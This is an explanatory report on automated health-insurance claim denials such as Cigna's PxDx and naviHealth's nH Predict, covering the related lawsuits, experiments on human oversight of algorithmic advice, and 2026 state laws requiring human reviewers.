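A doctor who reviews claims for a health insurer may never hear from the patient, whereas an injury claims adjuster has to negotiate with the claimant or a lawyer, who can argue for more money. Many states still rely on the reviewing doctor to catch mistakes before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx and naviHealth's nH Predict both kept a person in this position, but reporters and plaintiffs say that the person's decision had become a formality.

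### How PxDx put denials in front of a doctor

When a doctor's office bills an insurer, it enters one code for the service and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx list, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", shows the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for particular tests and treatments. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica described how Cigna used the list. Software checked the two codes on each claim against the list. If the diagnosis wasn't listed for that service, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files.

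Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed. All of that work would fit into

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed, this would have taken her about 40 hours. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

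Cigna's doctors could deny claims in batches, so the average of about a second per claim doesn't mean that they glanced at each one. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to "click and submit" 50 denials. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. His account is especially useful because he defends the system, arguing that individual reviews would be an expensive "administrative hassle".

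The counts come from a spreadsheet that tracked each medical director's cases. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims PxDx approved, and it didn't report whether doctors ever removed a claim from a batch. If they never did, the final decisions were the same ones the software would have made alone.

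Such short review times are strong evidence that the doctors contributed no medical judgment, but much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong, since a well-made list could identify many unnecessary tests.

### Why it paid to skip the review

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying many small bills was cheaper for Cigna than questioning them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid for every such test without looking at the file. Cigna estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

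If an individual review cost $200, Cigna would have lost about $65 on each of these claims by refusing them one at a time. Batch approval made the denials profitable. Cigna added the test to the list, although it acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would create "a negative customer experience".

Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but repeatedly declined to explain further. A former executive, Ron Howrigon, replied that Cigna had already been paying these claims, so it did not need a new system to approve them.

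PxDx did not stop patients from receiving a service, as Cigna says, but it could leave them with the bill. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal in a letter that said his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had cited his records, so a closer look at a file doesn't guarantee a better decision.

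Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without anyone looking at them again.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Older patients who leave hospital after a serious illness or injury may still need nursing or physical therapy. Much of this post-acute care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term rehabilitation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020, manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers.

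The nH Predict software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (September 2026). It then assesses the patient's mobility and mental capacity and predicts the length of stay and discharge date. For one woman who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, it predicted a stay of 16.6 days.

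A prediction like this can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to when a particular patient should leave. Suppose the software predicts 17 days for each of ten similar patients, five of whom need 10 days and five of whom need 24. The prediction matches the average, but if the insurer stopped paying after 17 days, half of the patients would lose a week of care they needed.

### Targets for staying close to the prediction

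Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated how naviHealth's staff used these predictions. The company told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). The series reported that employees sometimes argued for more time, but that the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. Employees who did not follow the predictions closely could lose their jobs, according to *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards.

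One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target can hardly have applied to every patient separately. STAT calls it an "overall" target, which suggests that the company added up or averaged the stays. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 850 days in total. She can exceed that total by only 8.5 days, and one patient who needs 24 days uses seven of them. She can allow more long stays only if other patients leave earlier than predicted.

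A target backed by a threat of dismissal is better evidence of deference than a high rate of agreement with nH Predict would be, because it gives employees a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the patient. Rewards for settling claims "at or near" the Colossus value, which New York regulators said Allstate would not offer, would create a similar incentive. A target can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If payment ends on the date the software predicts, many patients will leave at about that time, whether or not they have recovered.

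The company denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* said the software helps patients and facilities plan for discharge and that its predictions "are estimates only". When patients' families sued in November 2023, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

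The records of the woman with the 16.6-day prediction suggest that the tool was not used only for planning. According to Ross and Herman, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction when asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. Two days later she received a payment denial. The medical director also gave a clinical reason, but the prediction was part of the argument for ending her coverage. This was one case, and her insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth.

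### What the Senate's figures can attribute to algorithms

*Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives denial rates that insurers had not previously disclosed. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

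The rates also varied widely by type of facility. Rehabilitation hospitals provide more intensive therapy than nursing facilities, and long-term acute care hospitals treat patients who remain critically ill.

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
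| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

Something other than nH Predict must explain nearly half of UnitedHealthcare's increase in denials across the three types of facility between 2020 and 2022, even though 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The Senate figures imply that these two types of hospital account for about 22,000 of the 48,000 additional denials.

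Even for nursing facilities, the connection between nH Predict and denials is uncertain. The Senate data cover requests for admission, while nH Predict is best known for predicting the length of a stay that has already begun. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 does describe an employee using the software to "determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019.

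Changes in the requests may also have affected denials. During the pandemic, Medicare relaxed some rules on admission to nursing facilities, which by itself should have reduced denials. But the relaxed rules may also have encouraged hospitals to request places for patients with weaker cases. UnitedHealthcare received about 74,000 more requests for these facilities in 2022 than in 2020.

Insurers can also raise denial rates through training. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of this care and gave reviewers strategies for explaining denials. Part of the rise was a return to the 2019 rate of 57.3%. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used predictive software for denials.

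There is more direct evidence about another UnitedHealthcare tool. In early 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers, but could not deny requests itself. According to the minutes of an internal committee, reviews became faster, and denials increased because of evidence against the requests that the original reviews had missed. If that is correct, the model made the reviewers more accurate. But the subcommittee did not publish a check of those cases, so the model may instead have led reviewers to look for reasons to refuse.

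CVS's documents show that the company tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought should be denied. CVS told the subcommittee that its software could not issue final denials. Human reviewers could see the software's recommendations, although CVS said it did not direct them to look.

The subcommittee's staff called the denial rates troubling, whether they resulted from software or human discretion. The rates show that UnitedHealthcare became much more likely to refuse post-acute care, but not how many of those refusals a reviewer would have made without an algorithm.

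### What successful appeals reveal about denials

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, they base this on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, this would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and it would be unknown how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

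Patients who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. They are more likely to appeal if their doctor thinks the denial is absurd than if the doctor half expected it. Patients may also win by sending a document missing from the first request, in which case the original reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the file she had. But many people with excellent cases never appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can.

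*Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports newer figures from the inspector general of the US health department. The third column is the product of the first two and shows the share of all denials that ended in approval after an appeal.

| Type of facility | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
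|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Nobody appealed 82% of the nursing facility denials, so the share that would be overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 17%, if all of those unappealed denials were correct, to 99%, if all of them were wrong. The 18% appeal rate is about 90 times the 0.2% in the lawsuit, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of denial.

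A 95% success rate is still concerning, and KFF writes that it raises the question of whether insurers routinely deny this care inappropriately. KFF also offers another explanation, that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to give in to those it receives. If the insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can hurt the plan's quality rating. If this explanation is right, some of the reversed denials could have been correct, but the insurer would also have had little reason to avoid wrong ones.

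Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials for requests that naviHealth handled, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The rate for nursing facilities generally was 95%, so the difference is little evidence of whether naviHealth's decisions were worse than other companies'.

The same problem arises with PxDx. In a letter to Cigna, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed prior authorization denials. ProPublica quotes her as writing that "if these figures are at all illustrative" of Cigna's private plans, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The condition matters because her figure did not come from PxDx claims.

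Reviewing denials whether or not anyone appealed is a better way to measure errors. The inspector general reviewed a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below 90%, but would still mean almost 85,000 wrongful denials in a year. The sample covered many insurers and services, so the 13% figure is not an error rate for nH Predict, for which there is no comparable public figure.

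Even a successful appeal may come too late to undo the harm. According to KFF, the inspector general found that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many patients also owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of nH Predict, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their representatives want to sue on behalf of everyone UnitedHealth treated this way.

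In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the court can ask whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that software had replaced those people, whether or not the software was accurate.

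UnitedHealth wanted to begin with a narrow search for evidence about the named patients, but the court refused. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. She also ordered it to hand over records on the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend post-acute care, which could confirm or contradict STAT's reporting on targets. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data and medical guidelines behind the software. The plaintiffs may not need to test the accuracy of the predictions, but this will make it harder for them to do so.

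The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. She wrote that the Senate investigation had "confirmed" that UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. However, the subcommittee's staff dated naviHealth's management of these requests to 2021 and did not establish that the algorithm caused the increase.

The public has learned little from the documents so far. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the material will not be publicly available, although some may emerge as the case proceeds. Court filings do show that UnitedHealth has produced data on members' premiums. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs complain that the company has refused to provide the full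 bids it submitted to Medicare, which they want so they can calculate how much members overpaid.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to disclose their experts' statements in support of a class action. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported on September 29 that the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger group. No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care.

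Cigna is also still fighting a lawsuit over PxDx, according to the newsletter. The complaint alleges that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one claim a second. The allegation closely resembles ProPublica's reporting, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Humana faces a class action over nH Predict.

### WISeR and payment for averted spending

The original Medicare program rarely requires prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in six states. The pilot uses AI tools to review requests for a limited set of services, such as skin substitutes for wounds and a type of knee surgery for arthritis.

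CMS has contracted with technology companies to carry out the reviews. Their software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a service does not meet Medicare's rules. CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, and adjusts the payment for measures of quality, including the experience of patients and doctors.

Suppose a company receives 15% of the costs it averts, and its clinician is reviewing a $5,000 operation. The company earns up to $750 if she refuses the request and the patient never has the operation, but no share if she approves it. She may be paid the same either way, but her employer has a financial interest in her decision, as naviHealth did when it promised to save insurers money.

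The requirement for a clinician would not have prevented what ProPublica described at Cigna, where licensed doctors signed every denial. CMS could learn more by recording how long clinicians spend on each denial and how often they reject the software's advice. It could also have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and take back the company's share whenever a denial was wrong.

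## Experiments in which a person kept the final say

In an experiment, researchers can measure how software affects people's decisions by choosing who works with it and comparing the results. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates lack that comparison, so they cannot show what its reviewers would have decided without software. Some useful experiments come from work that resembles insurance, such as deciding unemployment claims and advising on investments.

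These experiments measure different outcomes. Suppose an insurer gives its adjusters software that suggests payments. Decisions become more accurate if payments come closer to customers' true losses, fairer if customers with the same loss receive the same amount whoever they are, and faster if adjusters close claims sooner. Whether customers accept the result is a separate outcome. If every adjuster accepted suggestions that were 20% too low, every payment would be wrong, even though claims would close quickly, customers would receive equal treatment, and those who trusted their adjuster might never complain.

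### Colorado examiners and a tool that drafted questions

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a public program for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. When a worker and a former employer give different accounts, a state examiner questions them before deciding. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that drafts these questions for examiners in Colorado.

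One language model reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The examiner picks topics or types her own instructions, and a second model drafts the questions. She can then edit or delete questions and add her own. The researchers trained the models on questions written by examiners whom managers considered among the most experienced. Because the state required its data to stay on its own systems, they used a small open model, LLaMA-3 8B.

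Eight examiners worked on 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four examiners, two with the tool and two without, and each examiner alternated weeks with and without it. Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing who or what had written either draft.

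The tool made no detectable difference to speed or quality. Average drafting time differed by four seconds, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with the tool. When examiners asked questions, those who used the tool asked slightly more (an average of 4.3, compared with 3.8), which means more work for the people who answer them.

Yet all eight examiners called the tool useful and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. According to Magesh and colleagues, it quickly confirmed that easy cases needed little work, but in complex cases examiners used the time they had saved to edit the draft. The high ratings may also reflect that examiners see a draft appear within seconds, but not how long the same claim would have taken them without the tool.

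The examiners improved the software's work. They sent its draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. The reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions, and they also preferred examiners working alone to the software working alone. This is good evidence that the examiners were paying attention, although the researchers did not plant errors to see whether the examiners would catch them.

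Magesh and colleagues also compared the new drafts with the questions the department had originally sent. The reviewers preferred the software's unedited draft in 54% of comparisons and the original in 31%. The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but there were only 90 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

Examiners without the tool also beat the original questions, by 56% to 26%. They may have been more skilled than average, or taken more care because they were in a study, and they had no backlog to clear. If the department had compared only drafts written with the tool against its old files, it would have credited the software with an improvement that examiners also made without it. The before-and-after study of Medicare agents could contain a similar error.

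The tool may have made the examiners' work more consistent. Two of them said it often helped them find new topics. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest the tool could help less experienced staff, which would make a claimant's treatment depend less on who received the file. But the finding rests on two people, and the researchers grouped them by survey answers rather than experience.

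Insurance adjusters also write to claimants for missing facts, so this task is close to ordinary claims work. However, the trial ended once the examiners had drafted their questions. Because nobody answered them, the trial can't show whether the final decisions would have been more accurate. The examiners also worked for a public agency and had no reason to save an insurer money. A stronger language model's output might need less editing, which could change the result for speed.

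### Bankers who could overrule an investment model

In 2021 a large German savings bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans to other people. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used the opportunity to compare advice from AI alone with advice over which a banker had the final say. They chose old loans from a lending platform, so they already knew which borrowers had repaid.

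The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans. It used seven facts, including the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, to predict whether the borrower would default, and was right 73% of the time in testing. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They earned money for correct recommendations.

After seeing the rating, the bankers still went against the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases. Some may not have realised they were doing so, because the screen showed the AI's estimate of risk but not its advice on whether to invest. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

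The version published in Management Science, *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, concludes that giving the banker the final say "does not compromise the quality of the advice." The results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because advice with the banker in charge could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points worse than the AI's to 2 points better.

The figures also give a rough idea of how useful the bankers' changes were. There were only two possible recommendations, to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. If both were scored on the same loans, then for every 100 recommendations

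errors repaired + errors introduced = 30
errors repaired − errors introduced = −3.

The bankers therefore corrected about 13.5 errors and introduced about 16.5 new ones. They changed many of the AI's recommendations, but were right to do so slightly less than half the time.

Earlier studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues had mixed results. Doctors, judges and supply chain workers often gave algorithms' advice too little weight, which can lead to worse results than using the algorithm alone. In another study, recruiters made poorer choices because they trusted a good AI too much and stopped paying attention. Other research found that people could improve on an AI when its explanations were clear. Magesh and colleagues add that people alone or AI alone sometimes do better than the two together, so an insurer can't assume that combining them will work best.

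### Why customers followed the banker

The researchers then offered the advice to customers visiting two of the bank's branches. Each customer received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, once before seeing any advice and once after. A lottery determined who would be paid according to one of their decisions.

Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 received the AI's advice and 42 received advice described as coming from a banker who had worked with AI. The other 43 received the same advice as the second group, but the researchers told them it came from a banker and did not mention AI. For each loan, the "banker's" advice was the answer that bankers had given most often. This removed much of the variation between bankers, so customers did not see how erratic one banker's advice could be.

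Knowing that a banker had taken part made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. Some of the advice differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, customers still followed it more often when they thought a banker was involved (79% of the time) than when they thought it came from AI alone (68%).

The bankers did not improve the AI's advice overall. Their recommendations and the AI's were each right for seven of the ten loans. They differed on two loans because the bankers corrected one of the AI's mistakes and added one of their own.

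Customers followed the advice about as often when the researchers did not mention the AI as when they did. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that customers were not responding to the idea that a banker and an AI make a strong team. Their follow-up online experiment pointed to emotional trust in the human adviser as the explanation. The comparison at the bank is imperfect, however, because the researchers told the two groups who knew about the AI how accurate it was but gave the third group no accuracy figure for the banker.

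Yang and colleagues also estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher when they knew a banker had worked with the AI. This exaggerates the gain in money. The estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff plus one, which gives total losses great weight. Suppose that 9 of 100 investments lose everything and the other 91 return €100. If only one loses everything instead, the average payoff rises from €91 to €99, a gain of about 9%. But the average logarithm rises by

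0.08 × ln(101) = 0.37,

which this method would report as a gain of about 45%.

Greater trust helped these customers because the AI's advice was usually right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such trust could hurt them if the AI were unreliable.

The experiment resembles insurance sales more than claims handling, but these bankers earned money by being correct, not by making a sale as an agent on commission does. The customers were also investing the researchers' money rather than their own. In claims, acceptance could work against the customer. Someone who believes a doctor has considered her case may be less likely to appeal a refusal, even if the doctor approved the refusal in a batch without opening her file. The experiment did not test refusals, so this is only a possibility.

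### Fribourg caseworkers and predicted unemployment

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the employment service gave caseworkers a prediction of how long each new job seeker would stay unemployed, so that they could identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. The caseworkers still decided on meetings, training programs and sanctions.

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Their 86 caseworkers first recorded their own estimates. The software then showed its prediction for a randomly chosen half of the cases, so the researchers could compare how the same caseworker treated people whose predictions were shown and people whose predictions were not.

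The software's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Ignoring the software would therefore often have been sensible.

The caseworkers' beliefs changed only a little. About three months later, those who had seen a prediction had shortened their estimates by about eight days more than those who had not, but this difference could be due to chance. The change seemed larger for job seekers with short predictions. However, only 37% of cases had both an initial and a later estimate, and by then the caseworkers had also learned from watching the job seekers look for work.

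Their actions changed more clearly, but not as the service intended. For people with predictions of 90 days or less, showing the prediction made a second meeting within a month about 6 percentage points more likely. These people were also about 7 points more likely to have found work within three months, with no sign that they ended up in worse-paid jobs. People with predictions above 180 days, whom the program was supposed to help, received no more early meetings than before. Sanctions, training and application requirements changed little in any group.

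One possible explanation is cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy cases to make their results look good. Arni and Körtner doubt this, because caseworkers who had not seen a prediction did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly.

They suggest that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Supervisors monitored how long people stayed unemployed, and a short prediction made a long spell harder to excuse. In their model, a caseworker who wants to meet the prediction must reduce the expected duration by at least

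effort = 1 − (benchmark ÷ duration she expects without extra effort).

Suppose the benchmark equals the software's prediction and she expects a man to be unemployed for 100 days. If the software predicts 80 days, she must shorten his unemployment by 20% to avoid looking slow. If it predicts 150, she already expects to beat the benchmark. If it predicts 80 but she expects 300, she would need a reduction of 73% and may decide she can't meet the target.

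This account fits the main result, but it depends on supervisors using the predictions to judge staff, and Arni and Körtner offer no direct evidence that they did. It also fits less well when the results are split by the caseworker's own expectation. Among people predicted to have short spells, early meetings rose by about 13 percentage points when the caseworker also expected a short spell, did not rise when she expected a medium one, and rose by about 6 points when she expected a long one. The estimates are imprecise, but under the model the response should be smallest when she expected a long spell. A short prediction may simply have made caseworkers more confident that an extra meeting would help.

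The most similar work at a private insurer is probably in disability insurance, where claims staff may help people return to work. If an insurer showed staff an expected return date and asked them about every late case, they might also give more attention to people who would have recovered soon anyway. But the Fribourg predictions were unusually weak and came from a public agency more than a decade ago, so the effect may be a different size at an insurer. The experiment also had no group whose cases the software managed alone, so it can't show whether giving caseworkers the final say was an advantage.

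### When disagreement carries a personal cost

A recommendation can distort a decision in a different way from a prediction. In a theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider someone who suffers an extra penalty, such as an audit or criticism from her manager, if she rejects the software's advice and is wrong.

Suppose that an unnecessary fraud investigation costs $500 and paying a fraudulent claim costs $4,500. An adjuster who considers only these costs should refer a claim when the probability of fraud is above

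500 ÷ (500 + 4,500) = 10%.

Now suppose that the software recommends an investigation, and that being blamed for ignoring it would feel to her like losing another $5,000. Her threshold becomes

500 ÷ (500 + 4,500 + 5,000) = 5%.

After considering everything, including the software's advice, she thinks there is a 7% chance that the claim is fraudulent. Paying it would be the better decision, and she has full authority to do so, but she refers it to protect herself.

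McLaughlin and Spiess propose that software sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is uncertain. This loses some information, but it lets the person use her own knowledge without having to override a recommendation. The idea is promising for borderline claims, but the argument is mathematical and does not show how large the penalty for overriding is for real adjusters.

### Professionals who oversaw biased advice

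The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight makes decisions fairer. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

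The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an addition test or played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed well. About a third of them worked without AI. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

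Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI's biased advice as the other AI's fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time. This isn't strong deference, since someone who ignored the advice and chose at random between two applicants would agree with it about half the time.

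The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could override a neutral recommendation to suit that preference. Removing bias from the software therefore does not guarantee fair decisions if the person making the final decision can reintroduce it.

The fair model for loans was also less accurate than the generic one, so a company that compared them only on accuracy would have chosen the one that discriminated. The generic model classified applicants correctly 92% of the time and the fair model 85%, although the researchers did not test either on a separate set of people.

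Insurance staff rarely choose between two customers. An adjuster usually sees one claim at a time, which makes unequal treatment even harder for her to notice. The stakes in the experiment were also small, and predicting how well someone adds numbers is very different from judging an injury. But the participants were working professionals, and the sample was much larger than in the Colorado and savings bank experiments.

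In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, recommends such guidance and proposes showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data could show an adjuster, for example, that she asks one group of customers for extra documents twice as often as another.

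## Laws that require a person to decide

Lawmakers who worry about insurers' software have mostly responded by requiring a person to make the decision. The experiments with bankers, caseworkers and recruiters suggest that this isn't enough by itself. Some of the new laws also regulate how the person decides, but others require little more than that a person be involved.

### One denial under six state laws

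Suppose a woman's doctor asks her health insurer to approve a scan of her injured knee. The insurer covers the scan only after six weeks of physical therapy. Its AI software finds no sign of therapy, marks the scan as not medically necessary and drafts a denial. An orthopedic surgeon who works for the insurer then reads the software's one-line summary and approves the denial after six seconds. She never opens the medical record, which includes a therapist's note describing eight weeks of treatment.

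A qualified doctor made the wrong final decision, and whether that decision was also illegal depends on the state. Seven states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had done so in 2025, according to a law firm's survey on Mondaq (2026). The table compares five of the 2026 laws with an earlier one from California.

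| State | Start date | Duties to disclose or report |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2025 | Written policies must cover the use of AI, and anyone can ask for them |
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Larger insurers report the share of denials "aided by" AI each year |
| Indiana | July 1, 2026 | Insurers disclose when they use AI to deny prior authorization or reduce a bill |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026, with rules on reviewers from January 1, 2027 | No duty to disclose AI, but the reviewer must sign the reasons for a denial |
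| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | No explicit duty to disclose AI |
| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Insurers tell the state, doctors and members if they use AI, and post a notice online |

### Iowa and Indiana: AI as the sole basis

Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets insurers use AI for a first review of a prior authorization request. When the question is medical necessity, AI may not be "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading the request. The governor signed the bill on May 13, according to LegiList's *HF 2635* (2026).

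In the example, the insurer would argue that AI was not the sole basis because a surgeon approved the denial. The patient would reply that the surgeon added nothing to the software's decision. The act doesn't define "sole basis", so the insurer's argument might succeed. The 2010 Allstate settlement had the same weakness, since it only stopped the company from requiring settlements "based solely" on the Colossus value. InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds* overstates the rule by reporting that insurers may not use AI to determine whether to deny a request.

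Iowa's rules become stricter in January 2027. If a physician made the request, the reviewer must be a physician in the same or a similar specialty who has the expertise to treat the condition. The reviewer must sign a statement of the specific reasons for the denial, and the insurer must attest to the reviewer's qualifications. The surgeon in the example could meet these requirements in six seconds if the software had drafted the statement for her. The act requires whoever hears an appeal to consider the patient's medical records, but the new rules do not require this of the first reviewer.

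The act's other safeguards may help the patient more. Her doctor can ask to speak with a qualified reviewer, and the insurer must arrange the call within seven business days of notifying the doctor of the denial. The doctor could quickly mention the eight weeks of therapy on the call, but only if the doctor has time to request it. A different reviewer must decide any appeal.

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) mainly concerns downcoding, in which an insurer changes the code on a medical bill and pays less. For example, a doctor might bill $180 for a long appointment, and the insurer's software might change the code to one for a short appointment, which pays $110. Under the act, an insurer can't use an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding on grounds of medical necessity unless an employee or contractor has reviewed the patient's medical record.

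Indiana's reviewer needs no medical qualification, so a clerk could do the review. But the reviewer must read the record, whereas Iowa's "sole basis" rule does not specify what a reviewer must look at. A surgeon who downcoded the bill on the software's advice without opening the record would break Indiana's rule.

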